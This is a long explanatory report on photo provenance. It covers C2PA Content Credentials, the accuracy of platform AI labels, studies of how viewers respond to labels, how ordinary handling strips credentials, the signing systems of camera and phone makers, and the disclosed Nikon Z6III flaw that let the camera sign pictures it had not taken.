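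The help page leaves moderate editing unclear, since it excludes all edits to sound or visuals in one place and warns only against "significant" ones in another. On the stricter reading, ordinary news reports could never carry the label, because someone has at least colour-corrected them. Instagram now has a label with the same name that allows minor edits, according to AiSeek's news summary *Instagram will require disclosure of realistic AI‑generated images and videos* (2026). A rule like that would suit press photography much better, but it again leaves open which edits count as minor.

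### Missed fakes

While platforms were labelling real photographs as AI-made, they were leaving most synthetic images unlabelled. In an audit published in October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos to five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33 per cent. In a second audit in March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 new items. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent of theirs, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105, or 14 per cent. Indicator posted only synthetic content, so its audits did not measure how often each platform mislabels real photos.

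Some of the gaps came from the same reliance on metadata that caused the false labels. According to IPTC's analysis of the March audit, Instagram seems to read IPTC's source code in ordinary metadata but not in C2PA manifests, while LinkedIn does the reverse. OpenAI and Google put the code in a manifest, and Meta's generator puts it in ordinary metadata. Pinterest reads both places but recognised only OpenAI's simpler version of the C2PA record. These platform practices are inferred from which posts got labels, and Instagram's may have changed, since PetaPixel's DALL-E image did get a label in 2024. IPTC recommends that AI companies write the code in both places.

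An honest editor can't predict how platforms will label a retouched photo. The same photo might get a visible label on one service, a line in a menu on another and nothing on a third, depending on where the editing program stored a short code.

### How viewers respond

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) reports the fullest early test of provenance information. The researchers, who included the Adobe executive Parsons, asked 595 people in the United States and Britain to judge visual posts with and without information about their origin and editing. The information often lowered trust in deceptive media, as its designers had hoped, particularly when it revealed that someone had combined several images. But when the record was incomplete or invalid, participants in some cases also stopped believing honest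 media, because they confused the reliability of the record with the reliability of the picture. The same confusion could lead people to distrust a real news photo with a broken signature.

The wording matters because viewers attach different meanings to terms that engineers might treat as equivalent. Epstein, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *What label should be applied to content produced by generative AI?*, tested labels on more than 5,000 people in five countries. Participants associated "AI generated" and "AI manipulated" with the use of AI, whether or not the content was misleading, and "manipulated" and "deepfake" with deception. "AI modified" and "AI info" may therefore avoid implying that a photographer lied, but may also do little to warn viewers about images that are meant to deceive.

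*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain. The label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines and people's willingness to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by people. The drop was about a third as large as the one caused by labelling a headline false. The label didn't specify how much AI had done, and Altay and Gilardi attributed the drop to readers' assumption that AI had written the whole item without human supervision. Headlines are not photographs, but Suess feared that people would similarly assume from one dust repair that the entire sunrise came from a prompt.

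Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and the European Union for *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*. Labels on AI-generated images made false claims less credible, but they also reduced belief in accurate claims illustrated with such images. When labels were in use, people found false claims more credible if an unlabelled, human-made photograph accompanied them, apparently because they took the missing label as a sign that the claim was sound.

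The current rules exempt minor edits, so the flood photo with a dust repair avoids an AI label. But that result implies that a genuine photo with a false caption, which also goes unlabelled, will look a little more trustworthy than it would on a site with no labels.

In *Labeling Synthetic Content*, Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) showed ten label designs to 911 participants, with a control group that saw none. The labels made people more likely to believe that AI had generated or edited the content, but did not significantly change their intention to like, comment or share. A wrongly labelled photograph may therefore keep its audience while fewer viewers believe the scene was real, which for a news photograph is worse than losing the audience.

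## What happens when ordinary handling strips the credentials?

A photo's manifest must reach a platform before the platform can read it, and the platform must pass it on before readers can check it. Ordinary handling often prevents one of these steps without anyone meaning to deceive.

### Missing records and failed checks

Suppose the news photo leaves the newspaper's website with its three manifests intact. One reader takes a screenshot, which makes a new file from the pixels on the screen and copies nothing else. Another sends the photo through a messaging app that recompresses pictures to save data, or posts it on a social network that makes several smaller versions. These services write new files and commonly leave out data they don't need. A blogger raises the photo's contrast in an old editing program, which copies the manifests across unchanged.

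The table shows what a validator reports for these copies and for two less common cases, following C2PA's version 2.3.

| Copy | What the file contains | What a validator reports |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot or recompressed copy | No manifest | Nothing to validate; "unknown provenance", an informational code, if a program uses the copy as an ingredient |
| Blogger's copy | Manifests that no longer match the pixels | A failed hash check; the validator rejects the manifest |
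| Copy with only a web address for its manifests, on a server that is offline | A pointer | A failure code for an inaccessible manifest |
| Copy to which a careless program added a second set of manifests | Two manifest stores | The same as if there were none |

If a file has no manifest, a validator should look for one elsewhere. The file's ordinary metadata may contain an address for the manifest, the web server may send one with the picture, or a file with the same name and the ending ".c2pa" may sit beside it. These methods help on the newspaper's own website but rarely on a social network, which has usually dropped the metadata along with the manifest and serves the picture from its own address.

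A validator gives very different results for the screenshot and the blogger's copy, but a reader may see no difference, because a website that followed C2PA's advice on failed files would show nothing for either. This avoids accusing the blogger of forgery, but it also hides the one case in which somebody has changed a signed picture without recording the change.

### What survives an upload

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test of whether Content Credentials survive uploading to social media. Reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that the file had credentials naming OpenAI as the issuer. They then posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. None kept the credentials on the video or gave users another way to see them. Only YouTube indicated that the clip might not be real, in a description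 that viewers had to open.

The Post tested one AI-made video, so its result may not hold for photographs, which platforms process differently. LinkedIn handled an image better a few months later, in February 2026, when Young and colleagues shared a picture made with Microsoft Designer, an AI design tool. The site automatically showed the Content Credentials icon, which opened further details. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the label appeared after the person posting had declared that they used AI.

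The Post's reporters could see only what came out of each platform. A platform may read a manifest on arrival and then discard it, and Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes keep it for internal purposes. That does not help a reader who wants to inspect a photo's history. Fast Company Middle East does not regard stripping as necessarily ill-intentioned. Removing metadata makes files smaller and stops users from publishing their home address in a GPS field.

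Indicator's two audits of AI-made posts counted labels, not surviving records, but they help to explain the losses. In the March 2026 audit, Indicator found that labelling depended partly on the device used to upload an item, so some records may disappear before the platform receives the file. Other files, such as those from Meta's own generator, apparently never had a manifest. In May, the Oversight Board (2026) expressed concern about reports that Meta was applying the standard inconsistently even to its own tools' output.

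None of these tests used signed photographs from a camera, so it is still unknown how many press photos keep their manifests through an upload, though the results give little reason for optimism.

### Finding the record again

C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the manifest in a separate database, called a manifest repository, and let software find it from the picture itself. C2PA calls a record that can be found this way a durable Content Credential. The link from the picture to the manifest is called a soft binding, and it can be either an invisible watermark or a fingerprint. A watermark slightly alters the pixels to hide an identifying number in them. A program computes a fingerprint from a reduced version of the picture, without altering the original, so that similar pictures give similar fingerprints.

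C2PA's *Soft Binding API*, a companion to the main specification, gives the example of a photojournalist who expects platforms to strip the metadata from a photo. Recovery would work as follows:

1. The photojournalist's editing program adds the watermark and then signs the manifest, so that the hash covers the watermarked pixels.
2. The program notes the watermark in the manifest and places a copy of the manifest in a repository.
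3. A social network removes the manifest and recompresses the photo.
4. A reader's browser detects the watermark and sends its value, with the name of the watermarking method, to the repository.
5. The repository returns the identifiers of the manifests that match, ten at most unless the browser asks for a different number.
6. The browser fetches the manifest, checks the signature and compares the hash in the manifest with the photo on the screen.

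The comparison in step 6 will usually fail because a hard binding does not match derived files, such as the social network's recompressed copy. The validator must then reject the manifest for that copy, even though it found the right one. The hash could match if the network had removed only the manifest, but not if it had also deleted ordinary metadata that the hash covered.

A successful lookup therefore shows that someone signed a record for a picture closely related to this one. C2PA suggests strengthening the link by storing a fingerprint in the manifest and comparing it with a fingerprint of the picture in hand. This guards against a watermark moved from one picture to another.

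Recovery works better inside a single organisation. In another of C2PA's examples, a company receives a freelancer's signed file and adds a watermark. It then stores the manifest in an internal repository and sends the file through old programs that strip the manifest. At the end, newer software reads the watermark, retrieves the manifest and includes it as an ingredient in a new one. A newspaper could use this method to keep a camera's record when a photograph passes through an old picture archive. Since version 2.2, ingredient assertions have had fields to show that a program recovered the manifest this way, so later readers can tell that the chain has a gap.

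### Who keeps the copies

C2PA expects news organisations and the makers of watermarking tools to run repositories, and it describes a lookup service that would tell a browser which repository to search. It keeps an official list of the watermarking and fingerprinting methods that software may use. It does not run a central archive, and Young and colleagues consider it an open question whether the collection of repositories should be centralised or decentralised.

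A reader's browser also needs software that can read the watermark. In 2025 OpenAI had a detector for the invisible marks in Sora videos but kept it for internal use, according to The Washington Post. Companies have a reason to keep detectors private, since a public one helps attackers work out how to defeat the watermark. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before anyone makes a detector public.

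### Near matches and wrong matches

Watermarks survive most ordinary processing of a file, according to Young and colleagues, and fingerprints still work well after format conversion, small reductions in size or quality, and small additions or removals. Neither method is exact. A watermark detector can miss a mark or report one that isn't there, and errors become more common when several programs add their own watermarks to the same photo.

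Cropping disrupts fingerprint matching more than recompression does. A fingerprint describes the whole frame, so two pictures that share a component won't match unless the entire pictures look alike. The picture desk's crop discarded half of the news photo's pixels, so a fingerprint of the published version might well not match the camera's frame. The desk would have to register a new fingerprint after the crop.

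Two different pictures may also produce the same fingerprint, which is why Young and colleagues want a person to review possible matches. Press photography makes near matches especially likely. A sports photographer shooting 20 frames a second takes pictures 50 milliseconds apart, and a lookup could return the manifest of a neighbouring frame. The camera and place would be right, but that frame could differ in the detail people were arguing about, such as whether the ball had crossed the line.

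Altered versions of the same photo are a more serious problem. If someone erases a distant drone in a program that doesn't support C2PA, the watermark and fingerprint may both survive and lead to a genuine manifest that doesn't mention the erasure. Young and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of fingerprints, since a small change can alter the picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint. Making a soft binding more tolerant of honest recompression also makes it more tolerant of dishonest retouching. The reader's only warning is then the failed hash check, which a harmless resize would also cause.

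### Sixty possible results

Young and colleagues examined what happens when software checks a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint in turn. They assumed that a secure online service had signed the file and that a database linked all three. They found 60 combinations of results and graded each by how confident a validator could be.

| Confidence | Combinations | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
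| High | 20 | The file's hash matches a manifest |
| Low | 10 | A watermark leads to a stored manifest, but the hash does not match |
| Lowest | 18 | Only a fingerprint matches |
| None | 12 | No signal that a validator can use |

These counts show how many combinations are logically possible, not how often each occurs. The validator needs the watermark in only four of the 20 high-confidence combinations, where it leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file exactly. In the other 16, the manifest is still in the file and its hash matches.

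A press photo that a platform has stripped of its credentials and resized falls in the low-confidence group, however well its watermark works. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider displaying only high-confidence results, and that companies make the weaker signals available to forensic investigators. Under this approach, the photojournalist's watermark would help a fact-checker more than an ordinary reader. They conclude that linking signed records with watermarks is the most promising approach, and that fingerprints are useful for manual investigation but can't provide high confidence.

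In C2PA's own example, by contrast, the reader's browser recovers the photojournalist's manifest from social media and displays it. The disagreement is mostly about how the browser presents the manifest. If it presents the manifest as the history of the picture on the screen, Young and colleagues are right to object, because the picture could have been changed later. If it presents the manifest as the signed record of a similar picture, and shows that picture's thumbnail beside the copy, the reader gets useful evidence and can look for differences. Few readers would make the comparison, but a picture editor checking a viral photo would.

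### Keeping the record in the first place

A platform could avoid the need for recovery by signing a new manifest for each resized copy, as the newspaper's website did. Young and colleagues ask platforms to preserve details of where edits took place and to let users download the complete manifest. They also suggest that platforms explore adding their own manifests when they transform a file after upload.

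California's AI Transparency Act will require part of this from January 2027. Large platforms will have to detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, retain it where technically feasible, and let users inspect it. Retention alone would not be enough for photographs. If a platform kept the manifest but resized the picture, the two would no longer match, and a genuine photo would fail validation instead of just lacking credentials. To prevent this, the platform also has to sign a record of its own edit.

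Young and colleagues worry that the law could also lead platforms to display every kind of provenance data and present an altered date or place as if it were as reliable as a signed one. Ordinary metadata follows recognised standards too, but anyone can edit it without leaving a trace.

### Records that outlast the file

Stripping metadata also protects people. A photographer who fears reprisals may rely on a platform to remove the camera's details, or may send a screenshot because it carries no history. A durable record can undo this protection, because anyone whose software can read the watermark may be able to find the manifest again.

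Private information redacted from a published photo can survive in a stored copy of its manifest. Suppose a newspaper deletes the GPS position of a source's home from the published photo, but the camera's original manifest is already in a repository. The photo's watermark could lead to that manifest, which still contains the position, so the newspaper would have to change or remove the stored copy too. C2PA's guidance for software makers recommends that repositories let creators redact or remove their records, but it does not bind every company that might hold a copy. The privacy protection that WITNESS sought for signed metadata in the EU's code matters even more for a copy that the photographer can't delete alone.

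Readers also give up some privacy, because a repository's operator can learn from a lookup which picture someone is viewing. C2PA's lookup service lets software upload the whole picture when it has no watermark to send. C2PA's design goals include letting users control data about what they view, so a browser that ran these lookups automatically, as in the photojournalist example, should make the setting easy to find and turn off.

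### When does a missing record mean anything?

C2PA reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of Content Credentials, but this figure does not show what share of the photos in circulation have a manifest. Young and colleagues expect most files to end up with no usable result until the standard is more common. When that happens, a validator can't distinguish a signed photo that has lost all its credentials from one that was never signed.

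A missing record is almost no evidence that a photo is fake when so few honest photos carry one. Suppose that cameras sign 1 per cent of honest photos and that one signed photo in ten keeps its record until a reader sees it. Then 99.9 per cent of honest photos reach readers without a record. Even if every fake also lacked one, a missing record would be only 1.001 times as likely for a fake as for an honest photo.

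Adoption by camera makers alone would do little to change this. If cameras signed 90 per cent of honest photos but only a tenth of the records survived, 91 per cent of honest photos would still arrive without one, and the ratio would be about 1.1. If 95 per cent of the records survived instead, only 14.5 per cent of honest photos would lack one, and the ratio would rise to almost 7. Whether a missing record will one day count against a picture, as IPTC hopes, therefore depends on platforms as much as on cameras.

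Even then, the honest photos without records would come disproportionately from old phones, from people who had removed their details for safety, and from places where few devices support the standard. Young and colleagues expect that the public may grow more sceptical of media without provenance as signed media become common, and they note in particular that ordinary people recording human rights abuses may have genuine pictures without it. A ratio of 7 could reasonably prompt a picture editor to ask an agency why its usual record was missing. It would be a poor reason to disbelieve a stranger's photo of a massacre, because the stranger may never have had a camera that could sign it.

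## What do cameras and phones sign, and does it survive later editing?

A platform can keep a photo's record only if the camera or phone made one. Leica was the first maker to build Content Credentials into a camera, the M11-P, in October 2023. Sony, Nikon, Canon, Google and Samsung have since adopted the standard, and Apple has built its own system. Makers differ in which pictures they sign, and this affects how much of the record survives editing.

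### The position in late 2026

| Maker | Devices | What gets a signature | What the owner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leica | M11-P and several later cameras | Photos at capture | A supporting camera (the M11-P cost about $9,200 at launch) |
| Sony | Eight Alpha models, the FX3 and the FX30 | JPEG and raw photos; also video, for news organisations | A paid licence, $24.99 a year for individuals |
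| Canon | Cameras in its system for news organisations | Photos at capture | Access through a news organisation |
| Nikon | Z6III | Nothing since Nikon suspended the service in 2025 | Not available |
| Google | Pixel 10 phones | Every JPEG from the Pixel Camera app | Nothing extra |
| Samsung | Galaxy S25 phones | Pictures that its generative tools made or edited | Nothing extra |
| Apple | iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max | Photos from the main camera in a special mode | The photographer must choose the mode before shooting |

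Sony offered its system only to news organisations until December 2, 2026, when it opened the part for still photos to everyone. *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers* (Pageau, 2026) quotes Sony executive Yang Cheng's explanation that "Most photographers do not have an institution behind them". The annual licence lets the camera sign. A photographer who also wants to publish Sony's findings about a picture, as a web page called a Camera Verify report, needs a second plan. The free plan includes one credit a month for these reports. The plan with 30 credits costs $7.99 a month, which brings the total with the licence to about $121 a year.

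Sony supplies a default certificate free of charge, but according to a footnote in *Camera Authenticity Solution*, its page for newsrooms, this certificate does not guarantee a valid C2PA signature. Photographers who need that guarantee have to load a certificate that meets a trust list's standard. A picture signed with the default certificate could therefore pass Sony's own checks while an ordinary validator reported its signer as untrusted.

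Other camera makers are behind Sony. According to Stout, in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*, Canon launched its system in May 2026, Nikon suspended its service over a security flaw and has not restored it, and Fujifilm and Panasonic support the standard but have not released anything.

Nikon (2025) announced its provenance service in August of that year with new firmware for the Z6III. Photographers had to register online, request a certificate and accept some restrictions on shooting. Even while the service was running, the camera did not add provenance information to pictures edited in its own menus. A sports photographer who cropped a frame on the camera to send it faster would have sent a picture without a record, while a colleague who made the same crop on a laptop with C2PA software would have kept one.

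### Every photo, or only the AI edits?

When Samsung brought Content Credentials to the Galaxy S25 in early 2025, it attached them to pictures that its generative tools had made or changed, and left ordinary photos unsigned. Credentials added by this phone therefore indicate that a picture was made or changed with AI.

Google chose the opposite approach later that year. Google (2025) explains that the Pixel Camera app on the Pixel 10 attaches credentials to every JPEG it takes. All 1,000 photos would have a record, and the 50 would differ only in what the record contained. Google reasons that people who see labels on synthetic pictures tend to assume that unlabelled ones are real, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues also found in their survey. The company prefers to divide media into files that come with proof of how they were made and files that don't.

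If a JPEG already has credentials, Google Photos, the phone's editing app, adds a record of edits made with or without AI. If it has none, the app adds a record only when the owner uses an AI tool. The owner of a ten-year-old holiday photo can therefore crop it by hand without creating a record, but removing a speck of dust with AI creates one, and its first entry is the use of AI. The rule is reasonable as disclosure, since Google can vouch for what its own tool did, but it repeats Samsung's asymmetry for every photo taken before the Pixel 10.

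Signing every photo also raises a privacy problem, because if a phone used one key for all its pictures, anyone could link the pictures to one another. Google avoids this by giving each photo its own single-use key and certificate. The phone can also time-stamp a picture while offline.

### Merged frames, generative zoom and raw files

A phone does a lot of editing before a photo is first signed. It typically takes several exposures, aligns them, averages out the noise and adjusts the tone of each area. The Pixel signs the finished JPEG, so its signature covers the result of this processing but not the original frames. IPTC's code for the process, computationalCapture, doesn't specify the number of frames or the time between them. This hardly matters for a landscape, but in a photo of a moving crowd, two people who appear side by side may have been captured a fraction of a second apart.

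The longest zoom settings on the Pixel 10 Pro are a harder case, because the phone uses a generative model to rebuild detail that the lens could not resolve. IPTC's code for merged frames excludes generative AI, so an accurate manifest has to record generative editing from the start, even though the photographer only pressed the shutter. This zoom does inside the camera app what World Press Photo forbids entrants to do with separate enlarging programs.

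Most of these questions don't arise with a raw file, because it holds the sensor's data before software turns it into a picture. Sony's cameras sign raw files as well as JPEGs. To keep the provenance record unbroken, the photographer has to convert the signed raw file to a JPEG in software that supports C2PA, which lists the raw file as the JPEG's parent. The Pixel signs only JPEGs, so a photographer who works from the phone's raw files starts without a signed record.

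### Can a camera tell a street from a screen?

A camera's signature shows that light reached its sensor, but the light may have come from a monitor showing a fake. Sony acknowledges that a digital signature alone cannot distinguish a real scene from a monitor, so its cameras also record depth, the distance to different parts of the scene.

The camera measures depth with the same sensor that takes the picture, at the moment of exposure. On a real flooded street, a kerb might be two metres away, a car ten and houses fifty, while a monitor showing that street is a single surface at one distance. Sony's software compares the depth data with what a real scene would produce and reports whether the subject was three-dimensional.

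Sony calls the check highly accurate but gives no error rate with that claim. Stout notes that the system may be unable to decide in some conditions. Distant scenes are a likely example, since a lens a few centimetres wide can hardly measure the difference between a hill at five kilometres and one at six. An honest photograph of something flat, such as a mural or a leaked document, should also fail the test for a real three-dimensional subject, so an editor would need to know what was photographed before treating a failure as suspicious. A crash staged with real cars, however, would pass. Sony tells individual photographers that its reports do not verify whether claims about what a photo shows are true.

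The depth data describes the scene at capture, so it cannot verify anything an editor adds later. Sony has a separate tool for examining edits, Modification Analysis, on the website where newsrooms check pictures. It marks the changed areas of a still photo, identifies composites and measures the degree of processing, including brightness and how much of the frame a crop removed. A picture desk could use these measurements, which a manifest often lacks, to judge whether a change in tone was moderate.

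These checks are Sony's own and are not part of C2PA. They work on pictures from Sony's cameras, and only subscribers to Sony's verification service can run them. Other readers can use a validator to see the edit history but not the depth result. For them, the newsroom or photographer publishes a Camera Verify report, which summarises the edits and identifies its issuer. The issuer can leave out some of the information. Sony presents this as a way to demonstrate authenticity without revealing the original picture, which helps photographers protect sources. But readers can't always find out what a crop removed, because the photographer may choose not to include it.

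### Apple's separate negative

Apple (2026) rejected tracking a photo through its edits. In the post introducing Apple Reference Image, Apple's engineers argue that an edit history is "vulnerable to compromise at any point in the editing chain" and that viewers cannot detect the compromise. They also criticise existing cameras for signing too late. If a phone signs a picture only after its software has processed it, an attacker who controls the operating system can change the picture before it is signed.

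To use Apple's system, the photographer selects a special mode, and the phone restarts its camera sensor in a state that prevents the sensor's own software from changing the pixels. The sensor signs the raw data immediately after capture, before the operating system receives it. The phone's security chip signs a few other values, such as the boundaries of the digital zoom. Two signed timestamps give the earliest and latest possible times of capture. The phone collects the earlier one in advance, on average every 15 minutes, and requests the later one after the shot.

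Apple calls the signed data a secure digital negative. If the photographer chooses to develop it, the phone sends it to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a group of servers designed so that even Apple cannot see the data. *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) reports that the servers check the signatures, do the minimum processing needed to make a viewable picture and add Apple's signature to the result. Apple briefed Sam Gregory, of WITNESS, before the launch.

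The photographer ends up with an ordinary photo, which anyone may edit in any program, and a Reference Image that shows what the sensor recorded. Later editing cannot break Apple's record, because the record isn't part of the edited file. If an editor erased the knife from the photo of the policeman, the Reference Image would still show it. A viewer could compare the two pictures without having to ask whether the editing program had recorded the right action or listed every edit. This is by far the strongest evidence available for a photo whose wide frame is in question.

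One drawback of this approach is that the edited photo has no history of its own, so a reader who sees it without the Reference Image learns nothing about its history. Viewers can switch between the two versions on the phone, and Apple has promised that other companies' software will be able to show both. A newspaper that blurred a witness's face could not publish the Reference Image without exposing the witness, whereas a C2PA manifest could record the blur without including the original. The photographer also has to choose the mode before taking the picture. Once the phone has developed a negative, it moves the negative to the deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless the owner restores it.

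Apple's critics have concentrated on the problem of people photographing a screen. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this soon after Apple published the design, and also objected that the photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Apple runs a private AI model over the sensor data to look for fraud, but Gregory points out that the company has not specified whether the model looks for pictures of screens. Sony has a more explicit defence against photographed screens, though its edit records are weaker than Apple's negative.

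The two companies also differ on anonymity. A Camera Verify report names its issuer. Apple signs every Reference Image with the same signature because it worried that other systems make photographers in conflict zones vouch for pictures with their own credentials, according to a passage from Apple quoted in *Apple's Verified Photography System* (Schneier, 2026). That criticism is fair to some of the camera makers' services but not to the Pixel 10, whose single-use certificates also protect anonymity.

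Apple restricted Reference Image in China and the European Union at launch, according to iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026). For pictures made with generative tools, Apple adopted SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, with iOS 27, as TechTrendsKE's *Apple Adopts SynthID to Label AI-Generated Photos in iOS 27* (2026) reports. Neither system records an edit history, so an iPhone owner who straightens a horizon and brightens the shadows gets no signed list of those changes from either.

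### From the camera to the newspaper's website

In 2023, agencies began testing how signed photos get through a newsroom, and AP and Sony completed a month-long field trial. They had to deal with the captions and credits that agency photographers commonly add in Photo Mechanic, a program for sorting pictures quickly, because a program that rewrites a file can destroy the camera's signature. Photo Mechanic's maker, Camera Bits, adapted the program so that the signature survived.

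Sony now sells or supplies tools for most of the route. The table follows a still photo through them.

| Step | What staff have to do | How the record can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Update the firmware, install the licence and load a certificate | The photographer relies on the default certificate, which validators may not trust |
| Transfer and captions | Use Sony's Transfer & Tagging app, version 2.2.1 or later, or a program that preserves signatures | A captioning program rewrites the file |
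| Editing | Use C2PA software and switch on its C2PA function | The function is off, or the program has none |
| Checking | Upload the photo to Sony's paid site, or connect that site to the newsroom's own system | The photo came from another maker's camera, so Sony's extra checks don't apply |
| Publishing | Sign the finished photo and install a viewer on the website | The website makes a new copy without signing it |

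Editing is the step that depends most on individual habits. A photo desk can buy software that supports Content Credentials and still lose the chain of credentials because one editor has left the feature off. The mistake would not be visible in the published photo.

For the last step, Sony offers newsrooms two unfinished tools. The Stamping Tool adds a new C2PA signature to a checked photo, with a link to its Camera Verify report. SignatureViewer.js displays the result to readers on the newspaper's website. When stamping a photo, the newsroom chooses whether readers see its C2PA edit history. If it hid the history, readers would have to trust the newspaper's signature and the report. The newsroom would also have to stamp each size of the photo separately.

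Sony's developer tools let a newsroom keep its existing systems. One runs inside the newsroom's own network and checks whether a file contains a camera signature, which helps staff sort incoming pictures. Sony (2026) extended it to video in March. A file can contain an invalid signature, so staff still need to run the full check before relying on a photo.

Video signing is further behind. TV Technology's *Sony Launches Video-Compatible Camera Authenticity Solution for News Organizations and Broadcasters* reports that Sony tested its system with the BBC's research department. Sony's cameras cannot sign 8K or slow-motion footage, and the service does not accept recordings above 222 megabits per second. Because a news desk usually wants 20 seconds from an hour of footage, Sony built a way to trim a section without losing the camera's signature.

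Broadcasters compared their progress at the Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union's Media Provenance Summit in Tokyo on October 13, 2026. Kodera (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* ("AI disinformation spreading in Ukraine"), reports that more of the still photos reaching broadcasters now have credentials and that this part of the system has begun to work. Footage usually loses its record during editing, because Adobe Premiere supports the standard but the specialist programs that news editors use do not. A station's archive, video servers and encoders, which compress the programme for transmission, would all have to support it too. Sony and Reuters demonstrated a workflow that sends live footage to editing almost as it happens, but this speeds up only the first step. Broadcasters want the record to last "glass to glass", from the camera's lens to the viewer's screen, which Kodera expects to take a long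 time.

Kodera lists five tasks for broadcasters: signing at capture, using the organisation's own identity, checking what their content system retains, requiring C2PA support when they buy equipment, and measuring how many credentials survive the whole process. The last task deserves more attention than it usually gets. If a photo passes through five steps and each preserves the record 95 per cent of the time, about 77 per cent of photos reach the end with their history intact. If one of those steps preserves it only half the time, the figure falls to about 41 per cent, and a newsroom that measures only the final result won't know which step to fix.

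The British government's Government Communications began a trial of Content Credentials on some of its own digital content in October 2026. Readers can check an item with a separate tool, such as Adobe's Inspect website, so the trial relies on people who are already suspicious enough to look.

### What the Conformance Program covers

A newsroom choosing equipment can't easily judge how well a camera protects its signing key. C2PA's Conformance Program is meant to make that judgment for newsrooms. The program covers validators, the certificate authorities that issue signing certificates, and products that write manifests, including cameras, phones and editing software.

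Products that write manifests receive one of two assurance levels, based on how hard it would be to steal the signing key or make the product sign something it shouldn't. Google reported in 2025 that Pixel Camera had reached level 2, the highest that C2PA had defined. The phone keeps the key in a dedicated security chip, and Google's certificate authority issues a certificate only after checking that the request comes from a genuine phone running the genuine app.

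Much of the evidence for an assurance level comes from the makers, who describe their own designs for C2PA to review, and critics have questioned how much the review catches. The level also doesn't measure how well a program describes edits. A program can protect its signing key perfectly and still record a dust repair and the removal of a person as the same action.

Each level also applies to a single product, but a published photo usually depends on several. Suppose a phone at level 2 signs a photo, an editing program at level 1 crops it, and the website's software, also at level 1, signs the final copy. Only the editing program's statement connects the published pixels to the phone's photo, so the link is no stronger than level 1. Level 2 is hard to reach on a desktop computer because its owner can usually install and change software freely, which a phone prevents. The best-protected signature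 is therefore probably the one on the unedited file, which readers never see.

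## How have false images obtained valid credentials?

In September 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon camera would sign a picture it had not taken. The camera's feature for combining pictures accepted an outside file, and the camera signed the result as its own photograph. Horshack did this without stealing a signing key or breaking the cryptography. Researchers have since shown that false dates, false locations and AI-made pictures can also get past validators.

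### The Nikon Z6III

Nikon added C2PA signing to the Z6III on August 27, 2025, with firmware version 2.00. Nikon presented the service, which was still in beta testing, as protection against falsified pictures for people and companies in the imaging industry.

The Z6III's multiple exposure mode can merge a new shot with a raw picture already on the memory card. Horshack had two Z6IIIs and had set up only one to sign its pictures. As PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes, the signing camera accepted a raw file from the other camera, merged it with a black frame of its own and signed the result. The signed picture, which showed red lettering that read "Hacked by Horshack!", passed the checks on the Content Authenticity Initiative's verification site.

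Within weeks the same camera had signed an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. This was more serious than signing a photograph of a fake on a monitor, which Sony's depth check tries to catch. The signed version was an exact digital copy of the AI picture, which never passed through a lens, so it had none of the reflections or screen pattern that can give away a photographed monitor.

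Multiple exposure is a legitimate technique, but the Z6III failed to check where the other picture had come from. If the camera had followed C2PA's rules for montages and listed both frames as ingredients, a picture editor could have seen that one of them came from an unsigned file. Instead, it combined the frames as an editing program would and signed the result as a camera capture.

Nikon seems to have anticipated part of the problem, since the camera did not sign pictures edited in its own menus. But multiple exposure is a shooting mode, so that precaution did not cover it. Horshack suggested that the camera stop signing multiple exposures. PetaPixel suggested instead that the camera refuse unsigned files as input, which would keep the feature useful but require the camera to validate every picture it combined. Phone makers can't adopt Horshack's solution because a phone merges several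 frames for almost every photo. They have to make sure that all the frames come from the phone's own sensor.

### Nikon's response

Nikon suspended the service by September 5, a day after PetaPixel's report. In a brief notice, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025), the company apologised and promised an update once it had corrected the fault. Nikon also switched off its own online verification for all its cameras, according to *Photo news*, a column on the German technology site heise.

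In an email about two weeks later, Nikon told the owners who had registered that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension, and that the credentials on their pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes the email, and Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* also reports the decision.

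Early adopters therefore lost the most, because the credentials on their honest photographs became invalid along with those on the fake pug image. The service had issued certificates for only about nine days, so the loss was probably small. If the flaw had been discovered after two years, Nikon would have had to choose between invalidating the credentials on two years of honest photographs and leaving those on any fakes valid.

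The suspension stopped new owners from getting certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which would remove the certificate. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* concluded that a final fix would probably require new firmware. *Content Inauthentication*, an article on a website for users of Nikon's Z cameras, predicted a fix "probably soon" and recommended that Nikon hire Horshack to test it under a confidentiality agreement. On August 25, 2026, almost a year later, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) noted that the service was still disabled. Nikon had not restored it by December.

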